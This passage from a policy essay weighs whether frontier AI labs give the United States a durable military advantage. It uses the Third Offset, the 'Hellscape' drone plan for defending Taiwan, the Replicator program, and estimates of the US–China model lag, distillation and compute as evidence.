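The Defense Department had paid for most of the technology behind the first two offsets, but the research organization CNA observes that the technology for the third came almost exclusively from the commercial sector. Silicon Valley companies sold to a global market and had little interest in products that only the Pentagon would buy, so the Pentagon had to become a better customer. Its new office in Silicon Valley aimed to sign contracts within about 60 days.

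One project began when Navy SEALs wanted to protect the first person through a door. The office found five engineers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who built a small drone that could enter a room, map it and show where people were. The contract was worth $1.5 million, and the SEALs had the technology within months. If those engineers had declined, the office could probably have found others. Hasik made a similar assumption about self-driving trucks. He thought any of Alphabet, Uber or Ford might perfect them before a defense contractor did.

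The lab leaders' argument concerns a much smaller group of suppliers, because only a few companies train frontier models. The armed forces can use the same model for intelligence analysis, cyber operations and planning, so one company's refusal could affect many kinds of military work at once. Gentile and colleagues describe an early sign of this problem in 2018, when protests by Google employees made the company reluctant to continue with Project Maven.

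The Third Offset thus supports only part of the need condition. It is good evidence that armed forces need commercial companies to build the best AI, but it cannot show that they need frontier labs in particular, because nobody was selling general-purpose models like today's when Work was in office.

The smaller number of suppliers does not seem to have lengthened the American lead so far, even though a few labs are easier to guard than a whole industry. Robert Work hoped for a five-year lead, while ChinaTalk estimates six or seven months. A lab that guards its parameters perfectly can still lose much of its lead to distillation.

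## Autonomous drones for the defense of Taiwan

The Third Offset ended without giving the Pentagon a reliable way to stop a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Since then, the most attention has gone to a plan to fill the Taiwan Strait with thousands of cheap drones, many of them able to find and hit a ship without a pilot. This is a clear case of deterrence by denial. It tests the effect condition more directly than the earlier cases because the plan's supporters have estimated how many ships the drones might stop. It also offers evidence on belief, restraint, duration and absorption. But no country has fought such a war, so the evidence comes from plans, wargames and the war in Ukraine, which is fought mostly on land.

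### Why an invasion fleet is vulnerable

To invade Taiwan, China would have to carry tens or even hundreds of thousands of soldiers across about 170 km of water, land them under fire and keep them supplied. *Hellscape for Taiwan*, a Center for a New American Security (CNAS) study (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2026), cites an estimate that the Chinese navy could land 19,000 troops in one trip. The Allies landed about 156,000 in Normandy on the first day of the 1944 invasion. China plans to add civilian ships, but they would be easy targets until Chinese troops had secured a stretch of coast.

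The first ships would therefore have to cross many times, so disabling one early would prevent more deliveries than disabling it later. Suppose China needs a transport to make ten crossings. If the defenders disable it on the first, China loses ten loads, but if they disable it on the sixth, China loses only five. They don't have to sink it either, because damage to its radar or navigation that takes several days to repair could keep it out of the most important part of the battle.

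Geography also helps the defenders. Taiwan has few beaches that suit a large landing, and they are small, so landing craft would have to come in waves of about 20. At 15 knots, each wave would take about 11 minutes to cover the last 5 km, in full view of the shore.

The Washington Times (2024) reports that Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, thinks China wants a "short, sharp war" that would be over before other countries could respond. If he is right, drones could help deter an invasion by delaying the fleet, even if they sank only part of it. Mearsheimer's theory leads to the same conclusion.

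### Hellscape

Paparo made the idea famous in June 2024, when he told *The Washington Post* that he wanted to turn the strait into "an unmanned hellscape". The Taipei Times (2024) quotes him as saying he would make Chinese forces "utterly miserable for a month" to gain time "for the rest of everything". In this version, thousands of drones would attack as soon as the fleet left China, delaying the invasion until American and allied forces could arrive to defeat it.

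Pettyjohn and Campbell think the plan suits Taiwan better than the United States. Drones launched from Taiwan don't have to fly as far, so they can be cheaper and more numerous. Their version, adapted from a 2009 RAND plan, has four layers and is meant to defeat the landing even without American help.

| Distance from Taiwan | Main weapons | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 80 to 40 km | Long-range attack drones, drone boats, undersea drones, some cruise missiles | Damage ships, use up their defensive missiles and break up the formation |
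| 40 to 5 km | Sea mines, medium-range attack drones | Slow the landing craft and attack them among the mines |
| Last 5 km | Small drones, rockets, short-range missiles | Destroy landing craft within sight of the shore |
| The beach | Small drones, mines, antitank missiles | Trap the troops before they can move inland |

The defenders would first have to find the fleet. High-flying drones or balloons over Taiwan could watch the strait, and small undersea drones could send short messages giving the time, place and direction of passing ships. Taiwan could then send weapons toward the fleet and rely on the weapons' own sensors to find targets, so it would not need to track each ship.

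Undersea drones would probably strike first. Some could let several ships pass before exploding, to improve their chances of hitting a valuable one in the middle of the formation. Drone boats carrying at least 180 kg of explosives would then ram ships at the waterline. Aerial drones with 50 to 100 kg warheads would be unlikely to sink a large ship, but could wreck its electronics. Unarmed decoys would fly among them. Chinese crews would have little time to tell the two apart, so they would have to fire at everything, using up the limited number of defensive missiles that even a destroyer carries.

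Closer to Taiwan, the large amphibious ships would stop to launch landing craft, whose only defenses against air attack are guns and shoulder-fired missiles. Pettyjohn and Campbell suggest attacking them with salvos of 15 to 20 drones from several directions at once. Other drones would lay new mines where Chinese crews had cleared a path. Taiwan would first have to develop lighter mines, because its existing ones weigh 600 kg or more, too much for most drones to carry.

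The drones also depend on other weapons. Chinese aircraft would hunt for the launch crews and might prevent many drones from being launched, so Taiwan would need mobile antiaircraft missiles to keep those aircraft from circling over the island.

The best evidence that part of this could work comes from Ukraine, whose drone boats have sunk large Russian warships in the Black Sea. But Ukraine could attack individual ships over months and years, whereas Taiwan would have to disable many within days, soon after a heavy missile bombardment.

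### Guidance when jamming cuts the radio link

People still pilot most of the drones in Ukraine by radio. A jammer near the target can cut the link in the last seconds of an attack, when the pilot most needs it. Ukrainian companies have a simple, cheap solution called pixel lock, the tap-to-target software that Grant described. A person finds and chooses the target, and the software takes over only for the final approach.

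A drone attacking a fleet 80 km away would have to do more by itself. It would need to navigate without GPS, recognize a ship and steer into it, possibly without any contact with a pilot. Most Ukrainian drones that guide themselves use cameras and image-recognition software. Pettyjohn and Campbell doubt this would work over open water, where a drone has no roads or buildings to locate itself by. They propose a small radar that locks on to any ship it detects. Near the beach, pixel lock might be enough, though developers might have to train the software on artificial images of the sea. A drone controlled through a trailing wire is also immune to jamming, but the wire is practical only at short range.

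A weapon that attacks any ship can't prioritize troop transports over decoys. China would probably surround its transports with militia boats carrying radar reflectors and devices that emit false heat and radio signals. Software that could distinguish the transports from these boats would keep many drones from being wasted on decoys, though whether it would need a frontier model is a separate question.

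The Pentagon has also had trouble buying software that could direct large numbers of different drones in an attack, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting relayed by Responsible Statecraft. Without coordination, a hundred drones could all target the nearest ship and waste most of their warheads on it.

### How many drones the defense needs

The number of drones needed can be estimated as follows:

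drones needed = transports to disable × hits per transport ÷ share of launched drones that hit.

The figures in this example are assumed. If Taiwan must disable 60 transports, disabling each one takes four hits, and 5 percent of the launched drones hit, Taiwan needs 60 × 4 ÷ 0.05 = 4,800 drones. If Chinese defenses halve the hit rate to 2.5 percent, it needs 9,600. If missiles also destroy a third of the stock before the fleet sails, Taiwan must start with 14,400.

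By the same calculation, if jamming cut the hit rate of radio-controlled drones from 5 percent to 1 percent, the defender would need 24,000 drones instead of 4,800. If onboard software could guide the drones autonomously and restore the original hit rate, the defender would not need the additional 19,200.

Pettyjohn and Campbell make a similar estimate with different assumptions. They imagine a raid by 100 attack drones, of which half work properly. Half of those get through and hit, half of the hits strike a ship that no other drone has hit, and one in five of these disables or sinks it. The raid stops 2.5 ships, or one for every 40 drones, so stopping 60 ships would take 2,400 drones. If only 5 percent of the launched drones hit a ship, rather than the 25 percent assumed here, Taiwan would need 12,000, with the other assumptions unchanged.

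By the same method, 50 Harpoon antiship cruise missiles would stop almost eight ships, so each missile would be as effective as about six drones. About 380 missiles could stop as many ships as those 2,400 drones. The case for drones therefore rests largely on price and on how quickly factories can make them. Neither calculation covers a mixed attack, which may do better than either weapon alone because ships that have used up their defensive missiles on drones are easier for cruise missiles to hit.

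### The wargames and the CNAS study

Wargames generally suggest that an invasion would be difficult even without huge numbers of drones. In the best-known series, *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, simulated a 2026 invasion 24 times under varying assumptions. In most runs the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion but lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. Their success relied heavily on submarines, long-range antiship missiles launched from aircraft, and American access to bases in Japan.

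These results raise a problem for the drone plan as a deterrent, because if Chinese leaders already expected an invasion to fail, drones might reduce its chances further without changing their decision. The drones would matter more if the defenders had run short of missiles. The results do not give a probability of Chinese defeat, since the designers chose the scenarios and the rules.

For *Swarms over the Strait* (2024), CNAS compiled a dataset of countries' attempts to obtain military drones, and of actual transfers, from 1995 to 2023. It also studied the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, and held a tabletop exercise to develop ways of using drones over Taiwan. The report concluded that China was better prepared than the United States or Taiwan to use drones in an invasion because it had a large and varied fleet of fairly cheap ones.

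They also found that drones had changed warfare gradually and had worked best alongside other weapons. Drones had the greatest effect when they located targets for artillery. A 2020 RAND report, which the study mentions, gave drones a similar role over the strait, where hundreds of them would form a network and guide American antiship missiles to the fleet. The CNAS researchers thought drones alone would not win a war over Taiwan. The exercise was designed to produce ideas, so it is weak evidence of how well any of them would work.

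### Replicator and its successor

In August 2023, the Pentagon announced Replicator, a program to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the August 2025 deadline it had delivered only hundreds, current and former officials told DefenseScoop (2025). The exact number is classified.

Replicator's supporters judge it more favorably. In Maher's *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (2025), the program's former director says it was on track when he left, a few months before the deadline. MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon had also put thousands more drones on contract. Others told The Washington Times (2025) that the program's more important aim was to change how the Pentagon buys such systems. That may turn out to be true, but drones still on order can't be used against ships. If Replicator had delivered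 500 drones, an assumed figure, they would disable about six transports, given a 5 percent hit rate and four hits needed to disable each one.

Some of the chosen systems were unreliable, and others were too expensive or too slow to build in large numbers. A few were unfinished or existed only as concepts when the Pentagon selected them. Most of these problems were in purchasing, manufacturing and organization, so a better AI model would not have solved them. They are good evidence that the United States had not yet met the absorption condition.

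In late 2025 the Pentagon dissolved Replicator into a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) within Special Operations Command. The group received $225.9 million in the fiscal year 2026 budget, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026). The $54 billion in the title is more than 200 times larger, which shows how far the Pentagon's ambitions have grown but gives little indication of how soon drones will reach the Pacific.

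At a March 2026 hearing, a senator explained that DAWG is responsible for larger one-way attack drones, while a separate effort, Drone Dominance, buys small ones that a pilot steers by video (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). The larger drones are more relevant to an American defense of Taiwan because the small ones could reach the strait only from Taiwan or from a ship dangerously close to the fighting.

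### Taiwan's drones and its budget

President Lai Ching-te proposed a special defense budget of NT$1.25 trillion, about $39 billion, in November 2025. The opposition-controlled legislature capped it at NT$780 billion, as Chuang (2026) reports in *Taiwan expands drone defense plans as lawmakers boost funding support*. The cuts removed money for drones made in Taiwan. In June 2026 the cabinet tried again to fund them with a separate proposal for NT$210 billion over six years, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes US$6.6 billion special budget for domestic drones* (2026).

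On August 27 the legislature passed its own bill instead, which allows up to NT$240 billion ($7.56 billion). The total is higher than the cabinet proposed, but the money will arrive more slowly. Homeland Security News Wire's *Taiwan’s Parliament Finally Passes Drone Bill to Back Hedgehog Strategy* (2026) explains that the cabinet's plan would have made its funding available immediately and bought roughly 210,000 drones and uncrewed vessels by 2031. Under the new law, the government can spend at most NT$40 billion a year and must get approval for the spending in each annual budget. The first money has to wait for the 2027 budget, and the legislature did not accept the 2026 budget until August 14 of that year.

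By the end of 2026, Taiwan will therefore have permission to buy many more drones but will not have bought any with this money. The law does specify the kinds the armed forces requested, including coastal attack drones and one-way attack boats.

Money may not be the main obstacle. The cabinet's plan averages about $31,000 per drone or vessel, and at that price 9,600 drones would cost roughly $300 million. Drones able to reach a fleet 80 km away would probably cost more, but even at three times the price, the total would be far less than the $8.1 billion Taiwan committed to 66 new F-16 fighters.

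Production is a harder problem. Pettyjohn and Campbell report that Taiwan could make only 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year but wanted to make 180,000 a year by 2028. Ukraine was making an estimated 200,000 a month. Taiwan's manufacturers also pay more because they avoid Chinese parts. American deliveries would add to the stock, but a sale Washington cleared in 2024 covered only 291 Altius and 720 Switchblade attack drones, according to FlightGlobal.

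Taiwan must also learn to use the drones. Based on limited public information, Pettyjohn and Campbell conclude that its armed forces see them mainly as tools for surveillance and short-range attacks on soldiers and vehicles. Training covers basic flying. They found no overall plan for combining drones, mines and missiles to defeat an invasion, a gap their own proposal is meant to fill.

### Depleted American missile stocks

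Drones became more important to American plans in 2026 because the United States had used so many of its other weapons. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* (August 2026) says that the American and Israeli war with Iran severely depleted stocks of air-defense interceptors and precision-guided munitions. The government and manufacturers are working to replace them, but this will take years. The report concludes that the American arsenal can no longer deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan.

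It recommends "precise mass", meaning drones, sensors and other systems that are cheap to build and that armed forces can risk losing. It supports keeping submarines and advanced missiles, but argues that these alone cannot provide enough combat power within two years. It urges the Pentagon to spend existing funds faster, relax purchasing rules and accept systems that are good enough.

The shortage is a serious problem for the defense of Taiwan, but the claim that deterrence is already gone is harder to support. For deterrence to be gone, China would also have to know about the shortage, think it made victory likely, and want Taiwan enough to accept the remaining risk. The CSIS games showed that the United States could suffer heavy losses even if it defended Taiwan successfully. A successful invasion could bring very heavy losses for China too.

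The two-year window also raises the restraint problem. Chinese leaders can read that American weapons stocks are low but will recover, and if they believe it, they have a reason to attack before the new weapons arrive. Two years is short enough to create the now-or-never pressure that Paul described. Taiwan's program would add drones gradually over six years, which makes a sudden deadline less likely but leaves Taiwan weaker in the meantime.

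Taiwan has its own munitions shortage. In April its defense ministry said that stocks would not last 120 days and that it planned 14 new production lines, according to Focus Taiwan's *Special budget needed to boost munitions, drone production* (2026).

### Range, weather and Chinese countermeasures

Distance is the main difficulty for the United States. Drones that fly from distant bases need long range and endurance, so they cost more than those used in Ukraine, and the Pentagon can buy fewer. *Swarms over the Strait* recommends that the United States consider storing short- and medium-range drones on Taiwan before a war, since transporting them under fire would be very dangerous. But it warns that the United States must weigh the military benefit against the political risk. China might see American weapons stored on the island as a provocation, which could start a security dilemma.

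High waves and strong winds would hamper small drones and boats, but they would also make it hard to land troops. China would choose a calm day to begin the invasion, which would also suit the drones. It could not choose the weather for every later crossing, so storms might interrupt both the defense and the invasion.

China is also preparing countermeasures. Chinese experts have proposed shipborne lasers, better electronic warfare and attacks on American supply lines, according to *Crossing a Hellscape* (Easton, 2026), a study for the U.S. Naval War College. Chinese analysts told Wang of the *South China Morning Post* that their armed forces could answer American drones with larger swarms using advanced AI. CNA notes that Chinese researchers read American defense publications for weaknesses in drone development, and that China could use its own swarms against ships. CNAS (2025) reports that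 American forces are poorly prepared for this.

China would also have the advantage in a long production contest, since its companies dominate the world market for commercial drones. Ukraine repeatedly invented new ways to use drones, but Russia adapted and built them on a scale Ukraine could not match. A technical lead in drones is therefore unlikely to last.

But the defenders may not need such a lead. Equal drone technology could still favor Taiwan, because a transport ship takes far longer to replace than a drone and the attacker has to bring its ships into the open. Drones have similarly made it dangerous for either army to attack in Ukraine. The duration condition is therefore less demanding for denial at sea than for a broad claim of military superiority. However, Chinese drones could also find and attack Taiwan's launch crews, so the advantage depends on how well those crews can hide.

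A blockade would avoid much of the hellscape. Chinese ships could stop trade without approaching the beaches, from farther out than the 80 km at which Pettyjohn and Campbell's first layer begins. Taiwan's long-range drone boats might reach some of them, but its mines and short-range drones would be of little use. Taiwanese officials think an enemy is "highly likely" to cut the island's sea routes in a war.

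Pushing China toward a blockade could still help deter a war. Pettyjohn and Campbell point out that only a full invasion would guarantee control of the island. An article from CIMSEC, a maritime security organization, quotes Easton's finding that Chinese military writers are uncomfortable with a long blockade because delay would make American intervention more likely. A government hoping for a quick victory might hesitate if only a slow option remained. Taiwan would need food, fuel and munitions, which drones do not supply, to make a blockade look unpromising.

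### What Beijing would have to see

Chinese officials have publicly ridiculed Hellscape. A defense ministry spokesman said its American advocates should prepare to burn in hell, and the military's leading media outlet called the United States a paper tiger. But Easton finds that many Chinese military experts take the plan seriously and respect the idea of using large numbers of cheap drones. Some also see it as an attempt to weaken China's resolve and make it spend money on countermeasures. He concludes that Chinese leaders find the ideas unsettling but are probably not convinced that the Americans have made them work.

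That is a reasonable reading of the public evidence. Chinese leaders can see that Replicator missed its target and that Taiwan's legislature spent most of a year arguing over money for drones. They may have less doubt about American intentions. Wuthnow (2025), in *Taming the Hegemon*, finds that Chinese military analysts assume the United States would intervene over Taiwan and might strike the mainland. This assumption reflects prudent planning, so it does not prove that China's leaders expect intervention. It does suggest that more drones would strengthen deterrence more than another American promise would.

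Beijing would probably be deterred only if it saw large stocks of drones spread across Taiwan, crews that train with them regularly and factories that can replace losses. It would also need reason to think enough crews would survive the opening missile attack. An exercise in which drones hit moving ships despite heavy jamming would be especially persuasive, though Chinese engineers could study it. Pettyjohn and Campbell recommend that Taiwan publish an unclassified review of its plans for drone warfare, partly to show China that Taiwan is ready to defend its beaches.

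Satellites and spies can help China count launchers and factories, but the quality of guidance software is much harder to judge from outside. This matters because China's estimate of its losses depends as much on the hit rate as on the number of drones. In the example above, if Taiwan had 9,600 drones and China expected 5 percent to hit, it would expect to lose 120 transports. If it expected its jammers to reduce the hit rate to 1 percent, it would expect to lose only 24, and might decide to accept that loss.

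## DeepSeek and the length of the American model lead

Drones might protect Taiwan even if China's were equally good, but the lab leaders' broader argument depends on a lasting American lead. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivaled the best American ones, and published its weights. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* recounts that DeepSeek claimed to have spent just $6 million on training, and that the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Many people concluded that China had caught up, but almost two years later, most estimates still put its best models several months behind.

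The DeepSeek case is mainly evidence about duration, with some bearing on need. It provides little evidence about effect or belief, because a higher benchmark score does not show what effect a model would have in a war or what Chinese leaders believe about it.

### Measuring the gap

People who argue about "the gap" often make different comparisons. Some compare Chinese models with American ones, while others compare open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's own service. Both comparisons usually leave out models that labs have not released.

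The gap between Chinese and American models looks similar to the gap between open and closed models because nearly all leading Chinese models have been open and the leading American ones closed. Anthropic writes that Chinese labs seem to be moving away from open releases and keeping their best models private. If so, the two gaps could diverge, and open models would become a less reliable guide to how capable China's best models are.

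Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, it compares the best Chinese model with earlier American ones and finds the last date when the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag since that date has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

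Measured this way, the lag falls when a Chinese lab releases a better model and then grows by a day every day until the next one. R1 scored 139.3 on the index. By December 2025, DeepSeek's V3.2 had reached 144.6, but no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released in April with a score of 146.8. The lag was therefore about eight months, longer than the average.

Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* covers January to May 2026. Its calculation counts a frontier model as ahead only when it is significantly better, which makes the lag shorter, so comparing its four months with the earlier seven does not show that China has nearly halved the gap. Epoch AI had put the open–closed lag at three months in October 2025, so by that comparison the gap had, if anything, widened slightly.

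In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which reports that the best open model in its cyber tests was GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Zhipu in June. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. The network had no active defenders, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

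Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released the larger Kimi K3 in July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluated it together. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, their tests included 41 real vulnerabilities in part of the Chrome browser, and K3 beat GLM-5.2 but fell well short of the leading American models. *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, gives their overall estimate of the American lead as about six months.

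The table compares these results with an estimate from Recorded Future (2025), a company that analyzes security threats.

| Source and period | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded Future, May 2025 | Chinese and American models | 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Chinese and American models, many benchmarks | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open and closed models, many benchmarks | 4 months on average |
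| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Open and closed models, cyber tasks | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| AISI and CAISI, as CFR reports | Kimi K3 and American models, cyber tasks | About 6 months |

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index describes the gap between American and Chinese models as "effectively closed", according to Tech Jacks Solutions. One of its measures is the Arena leaderboard, on which the American lead shrank from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent. Arena ranks models by asking users which of two answers they prefer, so two models can score about equally even if one is much better at breaking into a network. The percentage lead also can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores rise.

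Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute also argues that China has caught up. His case, as summarized in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, rests on general benchmarks where K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and trailed only the two newest American models. That is a strong result, but the benchmarks are public and may overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

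Undisclosed models probably make the real American lead longer. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. China has undisclosed models too, and a security specialist says in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* that the actual gap could therefore be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

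All these estimates measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01) distinguishes this backward-looking gap from the forward-looking one, which is the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier. A government deciding whether to wait cares about the forward-looking gap. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one index, as high as an American model only 3.4 months older, but the best American model already scored 60. That 3.4-month lag does not indicate how long Chinese labs will take to gain the other nine points.

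Claude Mythos Preview dates from April 2026. If Chinese labs keep to their average lag of seven months, one of them should match it by about November. AISI declines to predict whether open models will repeat the jump in cyber skill that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

### How a lead erodes

Ideas spread between labs even without theft. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes researchers gossiping, changing jobs and reconstructing methods from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models soon after OpenAI released the first one, o1. Once one lab has shown that a method works, others can pursue it with much less risk.

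Waiting also makes training cheaper. ChinaTalk explains that frontier labs pay high prices for new datasets and practice environments, which their suppliers often sell to others a few months later for much less. A lab that is content to be second can wait for the lower price, and it can also build on open-weight models.

Researchers take knowledge with them when they move, but most of this movement favors the United States. Qian cites research finding that, of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth as much as American labs and have fewer chips for experiments.

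Distillation, in which a lab trains its model on a stronger model's answers, is the route that worries American labs most. Labs also do this with their own models, and CNAS (2026) calls it adversarial only when a foreign adversary's developers do it at scale through unauthorized access. Toner (2026) told the Senate that Anthropic had found that three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges. About 13 million of these were MiniMax's, which focused on programming. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic later attributed a campaign of 151 million exchanges to Alibaba.

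The most valuable material for distillation is a model's step-by-step reasoning. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) describes reasoning as the most expensive ability to build and the one in which American labs have the clearest lead. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide the full reasoning and use software to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. But resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' questions and Claude's answers as training data. When a model writes software, its actions also remain visible even if its reasoning is hidden, and a Chinese lab can run the code to check which actions worked.

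Chinese companies get access to restricted American chips as well. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion in servers to China. Chinese companies can also rent restricted chips in Southeast Asia. Anthropic describes this as a gap in the law, since export controls cover the sale of chips but not their remote use. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 using banned American chips in Thailand and data distilled from American labs.

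It is hard to tell how much each route contributes. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the advocacy group America First Policy Institute, argues that a steady lag of a few months fits repeated distillation better than independent innovation. But the lag would also be steady if Chinese labs copied published ideas each time, as others did after o1. Some of the accusers also have policy aims. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai observes that the announcement accusing Chinese labs of distillation also argued for export controls on chips. That doesn't make the accusation false, and the account data are fairly specific.

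### Elbaum's proposal for early access

Distillation matters to the American armed forces because they increasingly build on commercial models. Elbaum (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that American military dominance in AI now comes from having better models, and that distillation removes this advantage before the Pentagon has finished building the models into its own systems. Firewalls around classified networks don't prevent this, because a rival can copy the public version of the same model.

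To show how cheap copying can be, Elbaum cites a 2023 Stanford project that produced a capable model for $600, compared with $82,000 to train Meta's Llama. The comparison overstates the power of distillation because the Stanford team started from Llama itself. The $600 covered only teaching an already trained model to follow instructions. A distiller still needs a good model of its own and the chips to train it.

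Elbaum proposes placing Pentagon liaisons inside frontier labs to learn what upcoming models can do. When the liaisons saw an important new capability, the Pentagon would negotiate to pay the lab for a period of exclusive access before public release. The Pentagon would then adapt the model quickly, using fresh data from the field and automated safety checks. An executive order already provides for up to 30 days of early federal access to some models.

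Thirty days of exclusive access before release would not add much. Suppose Chinese labs match a model seven months after its release and American forces need a year to put it to use. Exclusive access would have to last five months for American forces to finish before China had an equivalent, and a lab that held back its best model that long would lose customers to competitors. Exclusive access would also protect only against copying that depends on public release, not against a spy inside the lab.

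The proposal can work only if the labs cooperate, so it supports the need condition. But the short lead that Elbaum worries about also weakens that condition. If open models trail closed ones by about four months, an armed force that no lab would supply could wait a few months and download a model nearly as good. The Pentagon, however, would have reason to distrust the best open models because they are Chinese.

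### Whether a compute advantage compounds

Anthropic thinks the lead could grow instead. One reason is Amodei's claim that each generation of AI helps build the next. The company also argues that more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, so a compute advantage "compounds" into a durable lead. It cites a forecast that Huawei, China's main producer of AI chips, will make 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

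The record so far does not show this compounding. Washington began restricting chip exports in 2022, yet the longest lag Epoch measured ended in May 2024, and the gap in cyber skills has narrowed since 2025. Some Chinese developers are more pessimistic than these figures suggest, even though they have little commercial reason to talk down their own products. In January 2026 Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, said "the gap is actually widening", and the head of Alibaba's Qwen models gave low odds of overtaking the American leaders, according to TheWhiteBox's *US China War Guide for 2026 Part Two*.

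A possible explanation is that chips are extending the lead while distillation shortens it. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese counterparts, including what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Given how model abilities have grown with computing power, that alone should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. The institute thinks distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch observes.

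Each further step in ability requires a multiple of the computing power, so the lead should depend on how many times the advantage has doubled. Sixteen is four doublings, which makes each doubling worth 3.25 months:

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(American computing power ÷ Chinese computing power).

Under this rule, the American lead would return to 13 months if distillation stopped, just inside the range of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for by 2028. Doubling the computing advantage to 32 times would add only about three months. To reach 24 months through chips alone, American labs would need about 170 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals. Export controls can therefore help preserve a lead, but reaching the upper end of Anthropic's range would require something else, most plausibly AI that accelerates its own development.

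The result also depends heavily on whose computers one counts. According to Elbaum, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's high-end AI computing power and China has 15 percent, a ratio of five. By the same rule, that ratio gives a lead of 7.5 months without any distillation, which is roughly what Epoch measures. The ratio between leading labs is probably more relevant, since a few companies train the frontier models. But the difference shows that any estimate of the damage from distillation is very uncertain.

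Compounding may not have started yet. The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. If automated research let American labs make a year's progress in six months, a seven-month lag would equal 14 months of progress at the old pace. Chinese labs might speed up too, though, because Anthropic says they already use American models in their own AI research.

A rival can become dangerous even if it stays behind. A speaker in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* says that those who copy models through distillation stay behind the frontier, but that a constant gap of six to nine months becomes a concern once models pass certain levels of ability. America's better model may matter little if China has one good enough to guide its missiles to their targets.

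### Copying a weapon and copying a model

Military technology does not always spread this quickly. In a 2019 article in *International Security*, the political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli asked why China had not caught up with the most advanced American weapons despite years of espionage. Before the First World War, Germany could match Britain's new battleship, the *Dreadnought*, within a few years, but Gilli and Gilli argue that modern weapons are far more complex, with so many interacting parts that stolen plans are not enough. A country also needs test facilities, specialized suppliers and engineers who have learned from years of mistakes. The article's main example is the stealth fighter, for which China struggled to make a good engine.

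Model weights are more like a finished aircraft than the plans for one. They are files of numbers, and a thief with suitable chips could run them without understanding how they were produced. Unlike aircraft, they could also be stolen over a network and used within a week. By this reasoning, theft could end a lead in models almost at once, while distillation would reduce it more slowly and less completely.

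But a thief can't learn from stolen weights how to train the next model, which depends on the kind of experience that Gilli and Gilli describe. Chipmaking supports their argument even more strongly. After more than a decade of heavy state investment, China still lacks the most advanced machines for printing chips and cannot mass-produce the fast memory that AI needs. The American lead in chipmaking may last for years even if the lead in models remains a matter of months.

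A military system built around a model is also complex. A drone swarm, for example, needs sensors, radios and crews that work together, so a rival with the same model weights might still take years to build an equally good swarm.

### The missile gap

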